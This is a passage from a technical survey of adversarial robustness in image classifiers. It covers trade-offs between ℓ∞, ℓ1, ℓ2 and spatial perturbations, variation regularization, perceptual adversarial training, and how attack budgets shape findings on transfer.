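Tramèr and Boneh note that the proof extends to other pairs of dual norms, ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, as long as p is less than 2. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so the result doesn't cover it. Under ℓ2, reversing x₀ takes a perturbation of size 2, and reversing all the weak features takes one of size 2α, or 4 in the example, however large d is. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the x₀ rule still has an error of 5% and the weak-feature rule 6.7%. This matches Croce and Hein's results for an ℓ∞-trained network, which did far better under ℓ2 attack than under ℓ1 attack.

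### Rotations and ℓ∞ changes

Theorem 2 covers an attacker who rotates or shifts the image. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and let x₀ vary a little around y, with a standard deviation of 1/α. The weak features all have the same distribution, so moving them around changes nothing. The attacker's only power is to move x₀ to one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. The theorem states that every classifier has an average error of at least

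$$\tfrac12 - O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

over these moves and ℓ∞ changes of up to 2η.

The proof must show that moving x₀ can have nearly the same effect as reversing it. If the attacker swaps x₀ into a random one of the N positions, the noisy weak features there mask its value. The result is almost indistinguishable from an input in which every feature is weak, and the discrepancy shrinks as 1/√N. This is true whether x₀ originally pointed to the right label or the wrong one. An attacker can therefore mask a correct x₀, then choose a second move that makes the input look as if x₀ had been wrong from the start. The argument then proceeds as in Theorem 1, by showing that a moved input of one class looks nearly the same as an ℓ∞-altered input of the other.

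The bound is asymptotic, so on its own it gives little information about N = 49. Tramèr and Boneh therefore estimated the trade-off numerically for α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. A rule that uses only x₀ has less than 10% error against ℓ∞ changes, and a rule that ignores every position x₀ can reach has less than 10% error against moves. No single rule can have an average error much below 42.5%.

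### Linear classifiers

The conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 is older than this artificial task, and for one family of classifiers it follows from simple algebra. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and answers with the sign of the total. An attacker with budget ε can push the total in the wrong direction by at most

$$\varepsilon\|w\|_1 \;\text{under } \ell_\infty, \qquad \varepsilon\|w\|_2 \;\text{under } \ell_2, \qquad \varepsilon\|w\|_\infty \;\text{under } \ell_1$$

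where w is the list of weights. To resist ℓ∞ changes, a classifier should keep the sum of its absolute weights small relative to its normal margin, which favours using a few strong features. To resist ℓ1 changes, it should keep its largest weight small, which favours spreading the weight evenly.

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) draws on a result from robust optimization that makes this precise for support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier. Training one against worst-case changes in a given norm is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights in the dual norm. The researchers tried several penalties on a spam filter that checked for 200 words and on a detector of malicious PDF files that counted 114 keywords. The simulated attackers changed as few words or keywords as possible,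 which is roughly an ℓ1 attack. As this equivalence predicts, the classifier with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most gradually.

*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) similarly finds that sparse weights help a linear classifier resist ℓ∞ changes, while dense weights can be nearly optimal against ℓ2 changes. These results hold for real data as well as invented distributions. Unlike a deep network, however, a linear classifier can't discount unusually large values.

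### Concentric spheres

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, found a conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 in a task where the label of every unaltered input is certain. The two classes lie on spheres of different sizes with the same centre. The boundary farthest from both classes in ℓ2 distance is the sphere midway between them. In ℓ∞ distance, it is the set of points equally far from the two spheres, which has a different shape.

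One point on the ideal ℓ∞ boundary is the centre of a cube that sits just outside the inner sphere, with one face touching it, and is large enough for its corners to reach the outer sphere. This point is equally far from both spheres in ℓ∞ distance. In d dimensions, a cube's corners are √d times as far from its centre as its faces are, so even a small cube reaches the outer sphere. The boundary therefore comes within a distance of order 1/√d of the inner sphere. With radii of 1 and 3 and d = 10,000, the paper's formula gives a distance of 0.028, compared with 1 for the sphere midway between the two. A network that learned the ideal ℓ∞ boundary would be vulnerable to very small ℓ2 changes.

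Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms, but their example supports this only if an optimal boundary must be as far as possible from every point. Robustness can also be measured by the smallest change that moves any point across the boundary. The two spheres come within (r₂ − r₁)/√d of each other in ℓ∞ distance, so no boundary can stay more than half that distance from both. The midway sphere stays at least half that distance from both, so by this measure it is the best possible boundary under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Optimizing for ℓ2 therefore does not reduce ℓ∞ robustness, although optimizing for ℓ∞ can still ruin ℓ2 robustness.

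Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also dispute the common description of such failures as "overfitting" to ℓ∞. Mądry and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, which other researchers described this way, fell to 35% accuracy under ℓ2 attack and to 0% when the attacker could change a limited number of pixels by any amount. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network learned what it was trained to learn, a boundary that resists ℓ∞ changes, and that nobody should expect that boundary to resist ℓ2 changes too. Tramèr and Boneh also call the overfitting charge somewhat unfair.

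### Networks trained on a single attack

In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh looked for the same pattern in real networks. They trained separate CIFAR-10 classifiers on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, on ℓ1 changes of up to 2000/255 (about 7.8), and on the range of rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues had used. For ℓ1 they designed a new search that changes many of the values with the steepest slopes at once instead of only one. They tested the classifiers on 1,000 images.

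| Trained on | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Rotations and shifts | Union of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | Union of ℓ∞ and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ changes | 71.0% | 16.4% | about 9% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| ℓ1 changes | 53.4% | 66.2% | not reported | 53.1% | not reported |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | not reported | about 83% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ℓ∞-trained network kept 71.0% accuracy against a search with 100 steps and 20 random restarts, so its resistance to ℓ∞ changes was probably genuine. It still failed on most images under an ℓ1 attack, and it resisted rotations barely more than a network with no adversarial training. The rotation-trained network had no resistance to ℓ∞ changes.

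On MNIST the separation was sharper still. A network trained on ℓ1 changes scored 78.5% against them and 0.0% against ℓ∞ changes. One trained on ℓ∞ changes scored 91.1% against those and 12.1% against ℓ1, about the same as the 12.4% of an ordinary network. (Its first layer had learned threshold filters, which also misled gradient searches for ℓ1 changes.)

These networks date from early in the field, and their ℓ∞ budget was half of what is now usual on CIFAR-10. But *Generalist++* (2025) still describes a sharp drop in robustness when the training and test norms differ.

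Two results fit the theory less well. First, Theorem 1 treats ℓ∞ and ℓ1 symmetrically, but transfer on CIFAR-10 was lopsided. The ℓ1-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, three quarters of what the ℓ∞-trained network achieved. Second, the ℓ1-trained network resisted both attacks on 53.1% of the images, so ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes to CIFAR-10 images are not mutually exclusive in practice at these budgets.

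The other difficulty is that a lack of transfer is weaker evidence of a conflict between features than it looks. If resisting ℓ∞ changes required features that rotations destroy, ℓ∞ training should make a network worse against rotations than ordinary training does. Instead, the ℓ∞-trained network did slightly better, scoring about 9% compared with 5.9% for an ordinary network. The rotation-trained network scored 0.0% under ℓ∞ attack, which is no worse than an ordinary network, but no score can be lower, so this result can't show whether rotation training did any harm. These figures fit a conflict between features, but they also fit a milder account in which each kind of training doesn't affect the features needed to resist the other kind of change.

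### Attempts to put robust features into a dataset

Under the robust-features hypothesis, fragile features in the data make networks fragile, so ordinary training on data without those features should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by using an adversarially trained network to build such a dataset. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until the network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the training image. In principle, the two images share only the features that the robust network uses. A network trained on the adjusted images in the ordinary way gained some robustness.

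Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024), in *Not So Robust after All*, repeated the procedure starting from random noise and tested the results against a wider range of attacks. They made one dataset from an ℓ2-trained network and another from an ℓ∞-trained network. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD for these source networks and for the ordinary networks trained on each dataset.

| Attack and budget | ℓ2-trained source | Network trained on its dataset | ℓ∞-trained source | Network trained on its dataset |
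|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 81.3% | 87% | 73% |
| ℓ2, 0.25 | 82% | 48.3% | 81.3% | 41.4% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 75% | 20.2% | 66.3% | 19.5% |
| ℓ∞, 0.025 | 54% | 16.8% | 68.3% | 15.5% |

Garaev and colleagues conclude that robust features do not generalize well, especially to ℓ∞ attacks, and that attacks must exploit more than non-robust features. But the networks trained on the dataset derived from the ℓ∞-trained source scored 15.5% under ℓ∞ attack, while the source itself scored 68.3%. The dataset therefore did not transfer even the robustness that the source had. Because this failure occurred under the same norm the source was trained on, it can't be evidence that different norms need different features.

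The source networks are more informative on that point. Each did better than the other under its own norm, by 9 percentage points at the larger ℓ2 budget and 14 under ℓ∞, but both kept much of their resistance when the norm changed. The ℓ∞ searches took only five steps, so the ℓ∞ scores may be too high. Some of the apparent difficulty of ℓ∞ attacks could also come from the size of their changes alone. Garaev and colleagues found that successful ℓ∞ changes with a budget of 0.03 had an ℓ2 length at least 40 times their largest single change, which makes them roughly five to seven times as long as the ℓ2 budget of 0.25 allows.

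Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, explain why robust datasets work so poorly. In their replication, a network trained on a robust dataset scored 42.2% under ℓ∞ changes of 3/255. Under changes of 8/255 it scored only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network scored 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had counted a feature as truly useful only if it helps under several ways of learning, and took the gap between these two kinds of network as a sign that robust features are not enough for robustness.

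Crawford and colleagues disagree. They tested whether changes that fooled one network also altered the answers of four others trained the same way from different random starting weights. If so, the changes probably affected features of the data that all the networks had learned; otherwise, they exploited a blind spot in one network. Against the network trained on the robust dataset, fewer than 10% of successful changes of size 8/255 exploited blind spots by the researchers' loosest criterion. The network had evidently gone back to using fragile features. Their explanation is that robust features contain fragile ones as parts, so ordinary training can pick out the fragile parts even from a dataset designed to exclude them.

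This reconciles the hypothesis with the failed datasets, but the same measurements show a limit to what it can explain. By the same criterion, 36.6% of the successful changes of 8/255 against the adversarially trained network were blind spots. These remaining failures had little to do with features that other networks share, so a theory about features does little to explain them.

### From artificial tasks to natural images

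Tramèr and Boneh say that their distributions are much simpler than real data and that their theorems do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are unavoidable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial statistics of images, and that these statistics share some properties with the artificial task.

Even in that task, the conflict depends on the budgets. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η, three quarters of the one in Theorem 1, and raised the ℓ1 budget from 2 to 3. With α = 2 and an x₀ that is correct 97.7% of the time, the rule

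$$\operatorname{sign}\Big(3\operatorname{sign}(x_0) + \frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i\Big)$$

has at most 35% error when the attacker picks the worse of the two attacks for each input. The rule uses only the sign of x₀, so an ℓ1 attacker gains nothing by moving x₀ further once its sign has changed. No linear rule can get below 50% here. Deep networks can learn rules of this non-linear type, which is one reason to doubt that the linear results carry over to them in full.

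The ℓ1 attack in Theorem 1 is also a special case, because it uses its whole budget on a single value. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether attacks on image classifiers depend on such concentration. They kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to any one value. On one ordinary CIFAR-10 network (one without adversarial training), the strongest uncapped attack succeeded on 96.0% of images, and a version capped at 16/255 succeeded on 92.7%. Over 18 combinations of ordinary network, dataset and attack, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. The vulnerability of ordinary networks to ℓ1 attacks therefore doesn't come from relying on a few decisive pixels.

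Adversarially trained networks gave more varied results, and concentration can matter more for them. If a network resists every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, an ℓ1 attack can succeed only by changing at least one value by more than that. This holds whatever features the network uses, so it doesn't confirm that the network has a counterpart of x₀.

In the artificial task, unlike in natural images, no rule can resist both attacks, because the altered inputs of the two classes look the same. A photograph of a dog with faint noise or a slight tilt still looks like a dog to a person. This suggests that images contain features that survive both changes, and that the difficulty lies in getting networks to learn them. The conflict may therefore be avoidable for natural images, but joint training has not yet shown that networks can learn such features without loss. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity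 and Spatial Perturbations* (2022), the best network trained on both kinds of change fell short of the specialists in all but one setting.

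## Third view: training covers too few of the possible attacks

Adversarial training penalizes errors on the altered images that its search produces, but it does not directly constrain the network's answers to other altered images. On the third view, this alone explains most failures against a new kind of change. The features that resist different changes need not conflict, but training on small brightness changes does not teach the network to keep its answer steady when pixels move or colours shift. If so, a wider or better-placed set of training changes should improve transfer while preserving most of the resistance the network already has.

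Results from networks trained on a single unusual attack are consistent with this view. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained one CIFAR-10 network on StAdv, a spatial attack that moves each pixel by its own small displacement, and another on recolouring. The StAdv-trained network scored 53.9% against StAdv, but only 0.1% against ℓ∞ changes, 0.2% against ℓ2 changes and 5.1% against recolouring. The recolour-trained network scored 65.0% against recolouring and 0.0% against StAdv. An ordinary network scored 0.4% or less under each of these attacks, so training on one attack did little to protect against the others. The ordinary network's scores were too close to zero to show whether the training also made those weaknesses worse.

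### Source and target threat models

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, put the problem in mathematical form. Training uses a source threat model S, and the attacker later uses a target threat model T. Let L_N(f) be the worst-case loss of a classifier f under threat model N, averaged over all inputs, and let L̂_N(f) be the same average over the training examples only. The loss that matters is then the loss that training measures plus two gaps:

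$$L_T(f)=\hat L_S(f)+\underbrace{\big(L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big)}_{\text{sample gap}}+\underbrace{\big(L_T(f)-L_S(f)\big)}_{\text{threat-model gap}}$$

The sample gap is the extra loss on new images under the same threat model, and earlier theory had mostly studied this gap. The threat-model gap is the extra loss from replacing threat model S with T.

If T lies inside S, the threat-model gap is zero or negative, and Dai and colleagues call the attacker foreseen. An unforeseen attacker can make every change in S and some others. This definition does not cover a plain switch from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ changes, because neither set contains the other. To fit the definition, most of their experiments let the attacker use either the source attack or the new one on each image, so the resulting scores are union accuracies.

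### Variation and the bound

Dai and colleagues divide the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a top classifier g, which turns those numbers into class scores. They define the variation of h over a threat model N as

$$\mathcal V(h,N)=\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\max_{u,v\in N(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\Big]$$

Here N(x) is the set of allowed versions of the input x, and u and v are any two of them. Variation is the largest distance between the features of two allowed versions of the same input, averaged over inputs.

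The bound also uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change. If the loss has constant ρ, moving the class scores by a distance r changes the loss by at most ρr. If g has a constant of at most σ, then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal V(h,T)$$

To prove this, we compare the most harmful version of an input in T with the most harmful version in S. Their losses differ by at most ρ times the distance between their class scores, and that distance is at most σ times the distance between their features. Both versions belong to T because T contains S, so the distance between their features can't exceed the largest distance between the features of any two members of T. Averaging over inputs gives the bound.

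A small gap does not make a network good. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input has no variation and no gap, and it is useless. The bound also ignores S, so it can be large even when S and T are identical and the gap is zero. A tighter version in the same paper replaces the variation with

$$\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\max_{u\in T(x)}\;\min_{v\in S(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\Big]$$

This measure takes the distance from each version of the input in T to the nearest version in S, then keeps the largest of these distances. It is close to a formal statement of the third view. An image with displaced pixels may be far from every training image in pixel values, but it adds little loss if the network's features for it are close to its features for some altered image that training covered.

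### When the target is unknown

Nobody can compute either quantity without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore relate the target variation to the source variation, which training can measure, through an expansion function s. This function increases with its argument, is never smaller than its argument, approaches zero at zero, and satisfies

$$\mathcal V(h,T)\le s\big(\mathcal V(h,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor that the chosen type of network can implement. If such a function exists, the threat-model gap is at most ρσ·s(V(h,S)), and training can lower this limit by lowering the source variation. But s depends on T, so a defender who doesn't know T can't tell how high the limit is, how much it has fallen, or whether s exists at all.

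It does not exist if S contains only the unaltered input, because the source variation is then zero for every network, while the target variation can be large. The same problem arises with a network flexible enough to have constant features throughout S and very different ones just outside it. Any guarantee for deep networks must therefore rest on what training produces, not only on what the network could represent.

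Linear features are easier to analyse, and Dai and colleagues proved that expansion functions between norm balls exist for well-behaved linear extractors. For a single feature w·x, the limits are the same as for a linear classifier: the budget times the sum of the absolute weights under ℓ∞, times the length of w under ℓ2, and times the largest absolute weight under ℓ1. Neither the length nor the largest absolute weight can exceed the sum. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, adding the ℓ2 set to the ℓ∞ set therefore multiplies the variation by at most 0.5 ÷ (8/255), or about 16, and adding the ℓ1 set multiplies it by at most 12 ÷ (8/255), or about 383. The variation grows by exactly these factors when the feature depends on a single input value.

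So low variation under ℓ∞ changes gives a much weaker guarantee against ℓ1 changes than against ℓ2 changes. Croce and Hein's ℓ∞-trained network fits this pattern, with a much lower score under ℓ1 attack. The match is only suggestive, because the factors describe the worst possible linear feature, not the features their network learned.

### Variation regularization

The bound suggests a training method. Variation regularization adds the source variation to the usual loss, with a strength λ:

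$$\min_f\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{u\in S(x_i)}\ell\big(f(u),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{u,v\in S(x_i)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\Big]$$

To estimate the second term, the algorithm starts from two random points in S(x) and moves both by gradient steps that push their features apart. This search does not use the label. In most of the experiments, h was the whole network, so the method kept the class scores close together.

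Dai and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. In the table, each column to the right of the source attack gives accuracy when the attacker can use both that column's attack and the source attack. The last column combines all the attacks shown and adds a recolouring attack.

| Strength λ | Unaltered images | Source: ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, 1 | StAdv | All attacks |
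|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 34.72% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| 0.25 | 87.49% | 68.66% | 11.59% | 39.06% | 10.78% | 6.11% |
| 0.5 | 85.75% | 68.93% | 13.42% | 41.90% | 20.13% | 9.25% |
| 1 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 40.74% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

At a regularization strength of 0.5, accuracy against StAdv rose from 0.76% to 20.13%, although training included no spatial changes. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.49% to 85.75%. Across three repeated runs, accuracy against StAdv averaged 18.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, compared with 1.2% without regularization.

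Accuracy under the source attack rose slightly, so the network did not trade ℓ2 resistance for spatial resistance. This is good evidence that the two don't have to conflict, at least up to this level. It is weaker evidence that coverage was the problem, because the regularized network trained on exactly the same set of changes, S. Ordinary adversarial training controls only the loss at the worst point the search finds, while the extra term also discourages large differences between any two points in S. Some of the missing transfer therefore came from constraining the network too loosely inside S rather than from the size of S.

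But the method's score under all attacks stayed below 12%, less than half of what the same design reached after training on the test attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a strength of 0.75 raised the StAdv score only from 1.80% to 5.12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 60.92% to 51.53%. Training can also take three times as long.

Gradient masking could in principle produce such gains. This looks unlikely for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, because the gradient-free Square Attack did not lower the regularized networks' scores further. The researchers ran no comparable check for StAdv. In another of their experiments, the number of search steps mattered for an attack outside the norm balls. A network trained on a ten-step recolouring attack scored 86.62% against ten steps but 39.11% against 100 steps within the same limit. With variation regularization at a strength of 1, a network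 scored 72.92% against 100 steps, so the method can also improve transfer between searches of different lengths.

### How well the bound predicts the loss

To see whether expansion functions exist in practice, Dai and colleagues measured source and target variation for 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks and fitted the lowest straight line through the origin that stayed above every point. They then used its slope to predict the loss under the target attack.

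| Source and target | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Predicted, regularized | Measured, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 to ℓ∞ 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| ℓ2 0.5 to ℓ∞ 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| ℓ2 0.5 to StAdv | 16.51 | 12.26 | 4.88 | 2.10 |
| ℓ2 0.5 to ℓ2 1 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

Most of the predictions are far too high, and by very different amounts. The prediction for ℓ∞ changes in the second row is higher than the one for StAdv in the third, yet StAdv caused more than four times the loss. In the last row, the measured loss is above the predicted limit for both networks, which could not happen if the limit were a valid upper bound. One possible reason is that the gradient search used to estimate the variation can miss its maximum. The bound therefore gives a reason to reduce variation, but it does not give a usable estimate of how a network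 will do against a new attack.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Instead of demanding more within a norm ball, Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the ball with a much broader set, which is meant to approximate every change that a person would not notice. They measured the distance between two images with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), an existing measure that compares the internal activations of a neural network when it processes each image. At every position in a chosen layer, LPIPS scales the activations to unit length. It then divides them by the square root of the layer's width times its height, and joins the results from all chosen layers into one long list φ(x). The distance is

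$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Perceptual adversarial training solves the usual min-max problem over all images within a distance ε of the original, where the distance is computed from a network's activations. That network can be the classifier itself or a separate one. Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier, as the separate network. Bringing an image back within the limit after each step takes a lot of computation, so the training search instead subtracts a penalty from its objective whenever an image is too far from the original. The penalty's weight grows tenfold during the search, but some images still end up outside the limit.

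In an online study, people saw an original image and an altered one for a second each and judged whether they were the same. Across seven types of attack, the AlexNet distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Pixel distances vary widely between attacks that are about equally noticeable. An ℓ2 ball would need a huge radius to contain typical spatial and recolouring changes, and training with such a large radius works poorly. A moderate limit on perceptual distance can cover many kinds of change.

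The main test used five attacks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One of them, the JPEG attack, alters the JPEG-encoded form of the image. The perceptual network in the table used its own activations to measure distance.

| Trained on | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | StAdv | Recolouring | Union of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
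| ℓ∞ changes | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 changes | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual changes | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

The perceptual network had a union accuracy of 32.5%, compared with 12.3% after ℓ2 training and 0.5% after ℓ∞ training. Nearly all of its advantage over the ℓ2-trained network came from StAdv and recolouring. It was one to four points less accurate than the ℓ2-trained network on unaltered images and under the other three attacks, but a sharp conflict between features should have caused larger losses.

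### Does the perceptual set already contain the test attacks?

Dai and colleagues argue that this result shows less transfer than it seems to, because the perceptual attack is the strongest of those tested and its threat model contains a large portion of the others. Much of the test therefore used what they call a foreseen attacker, and a network that resists the kinds of changes covered in its training has not shown that it generalizes to other kinds.

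Laidlaw and colleagues describe the norm and spatial threat models as nearly contained in the perceptual one. They also found that almost every ImageNet-100 image vulnerable to ℓ2 or StAdv attacks was vulnerable to the perceptual attack. That overlap doesn't prove near-containment, because two attacks can make a network misclassify the same photograph through different changes.

The distances of the test images from the originals are more informative. On CIFAR-10, the average test attack produced images at a distance of 1.13 as measured by AlexNet, 13% beyond the training limit of 1.0. As measured by a perceptually trained classifier, the average was 0.88, 76% beyond the limit of 0.5 for networks that used their own activations. These figures would put the typical test image outside the training sets, except that the training search also overshot its limits. Training at a limit of 0.5 with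 a step that returned images to the set gave about the same results as training at 0.4 without it, which suggests that the overshoot extended the real limit by about a quarter. If the same held for AlexNet, its effective limit was about 1.25, and the average test attack was within it.

This explanation fits the network that used its own activations less well. Even with a quarter added, its limit would be about 0.63, well short of 0.88, yet its union accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21.9%. Networks trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes scored 1.0% and 4.0% on the same four attacks. Some of the first network's resistance therefore probably extended beyond the changes it was trained on.

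Even if the perceptual set had contained every test attack, that would have guaranteed robustness only for images on which the network resisted the whole set. The strongest perceptual attack reduced the ImageNet-100 network's accuracy to 2.4%, so the guarantee would have covered only 2.4% of images, far fewer than the 32.5% that the network classified correctly under all five attacks.

The objection is therefore a fair criticism of the claim that perceptual training protects against unforeseen attacks in general, but it does not weaken the third view. If the network did well because its training reached most of the test attacks, then earlier networks did worse because their training reached too few. The size of the set also had a large effect. When Laidlaw and colleagues added the step that kept training images within the limit, union accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 21.9% to 5.8%.

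Variation regularization can partly replace a larger training limit. Dai and colleagues combined it with AlexNet-based perceptual training on CIFAR-10. With a training limit of 0.5, regularization raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9%. With a limit of 1, union accuracy was already 27.8% and rose only to 28.8%. The gain at the smaller limit involved some trade-off between kinds of robustness, because accuracy fell by about seven points under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

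### Size and placement of the training set

Training on a larger set of perturbations helps against another attack only if the set covers more of the changes that attack makes. Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the StAdv limit in training and tested the network at the original limit. Its accuracy against StAdv rose from 53.9% to 76.1%, above the 64.5% of the best perceptual network. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%, and its union accuracy from 0.0% to 0.2%. Training with larger displacements covered more spatial changes, but small brightness changes remained almost as harmful as before.

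Training on some norm balls seems to transfer better than training on others. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), a benchmark of unusual attacks, found that models resisted these attacks better after ℓ2 training than after ℓ∞ training. The ImageNet-100 scores above show the same advantage for ℓ2. In the paper's ImageNet experiments, ℓ2 training was hard to improve on with adversarial training alone, and joint training added little.

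*Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) extended the set of training attacks by allowing larger changes where people would pay least attention. The ℓ2 limit was 2 in the foreground of a photograph and 20 in the background. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the resulting network resisted ℓ∞ attacks clearly better than one trained on ordinary ℓ2 changes of up to 2. It also did moderately better against large versions of an attack that alters a limited number of pixels. The comparison network was trained with a much smaller limit on total change, so the experiment can't separate the effect of where the changes were allowed from the effect of their size. The test set had only 100 images.

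### Results since 2025

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) removed the requirement that the target set contain the source set. Its bound on the difference between two attacks' worst-case losses adds together the largest distance each attack can move the class scores from those of the unaltered image. Training can reduce this distance for a known attack, but the distance for an unknown attack remains unknown.

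They turned the known distance into a penalty and tested it on a larger CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 changes. Accuracy under StAdv alone rose from 2.08% to 48.23%, while accuracy under ℓ2 attack barely changed, from 69.70% to 69.84%. Union accuracy over ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and recolouring attacks rose from 1.24% to 31.27%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than two points. These scores are much higher than those of the 2022 ResNet-18, although the network, the penalty and the scoring all differ. The StAdv search took only 20 steps, so a longer search might lower the accuracy under StAdv.

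Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues got much less favourable results when they compared several penalties, including variation regularization, on twelve attacks, among them artificial snow, elastic distortion and kaleidoscope patterns. The best union accuracy was 8.36%, from an ℓ∞-trained network with a penalty based on random noise, compared with 1.31% without the penalty. The penalty raised average accuracy over the twelve attacks only from 48.66% to 51.63%, and it reduced accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 50.98% to 40.59% and accuracy on unaltered images from 85.53% to 78.04%. High accuracy on four attacks is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a longer list.

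Other recent work treats the problem as unsolved. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines which design choices help networks trained on ℓ∞ perturbations resist perturbations they weren't trained on. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) finds that adversarial training, including perceptual adversarial training, gives limited protection against unseen norms. Purification, which tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification, transferred better between norms, although adversarial training transferred better between different search methods within the ℓ∞ threat model.

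Training on a wider range of attacks has worked more clearly for changes of different sizes than for changes of different kinds. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a single network over a range of budgets, which limit the size of the change, and gave it the budget as an extra input. The network matched or outperformed separate networks that each specialized in one budget, and it also resisted changes at budgets not used in training.

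## Fourth view: poor transfer partly reflects how attacks are sized and paired

To test transfer between different kinds of change, researchers have to choose a maximum size, or budget, for each, because no common unit relates a change in brightness to a displacement of pixels. If the test budget is very large, every network fails, including one trained on the test attack. If it is very small, almost any adversarially trained network passes. A finding of poor transfer is therefore specific to the budgets and the pair of attacks used. On the fourth view, some reported failures result largely from these choices, and other failures go unnoticed because the test budget was too small to reveal them.

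This view explains little about failures within a single threat model. For instance, Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network, trained on one-step attacks, failed against an iterated attack with the same budget, so measuring the budgets in different units could not narrow the gap.

### A grid of 32 attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, made the most direct study of the problem. Earlier comparisons had used smaller images and only one size of each attack. They used full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and five types of attack: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, JPEG and elastic deformation, which smoothly warps the image. Each type came in six or seven sizes, each double the previous one, for a total of 32 attacks. They trained ResNet-50 networks (a standard image classifier) on each type at a range of sizes and tested every network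 against all 32 attacks.

To make the columns comparable, they proposed a rule for the range of sizes:

- At the smallest size, a network trained on the attack should be about as accurate as an ordinary network is on unaltered images.
- At the largest size, the attack should substantially reduce accuracy even after training on it, or alter images enough to confuse people.

For every type of attack, a range chosen this way runs from nearly harmless to nearly impossible to defend against. The units no longer matter much, because both ends of the range depend on how well the network can learn to resist the attack.

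To show what happens without the rule, they removed the small sizes of the ℓ1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large sizes of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks from their grid. The ℓ1 attack then looked stronger than the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks, and training on other attacks seemed to give almost no protection against elastic deformation. Both impressions were false. In the full grid, training on the other attacks did protect against weak elastic deformation.

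A poorly chosen range of attack sizes can also hide a failure. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* describes an ℓ2-trained network that appears to resist small elastic deformations well, but whose accuracy collapses under larger ones. An evaluation could therefore show good transfer or none, depending on which sizes it included.

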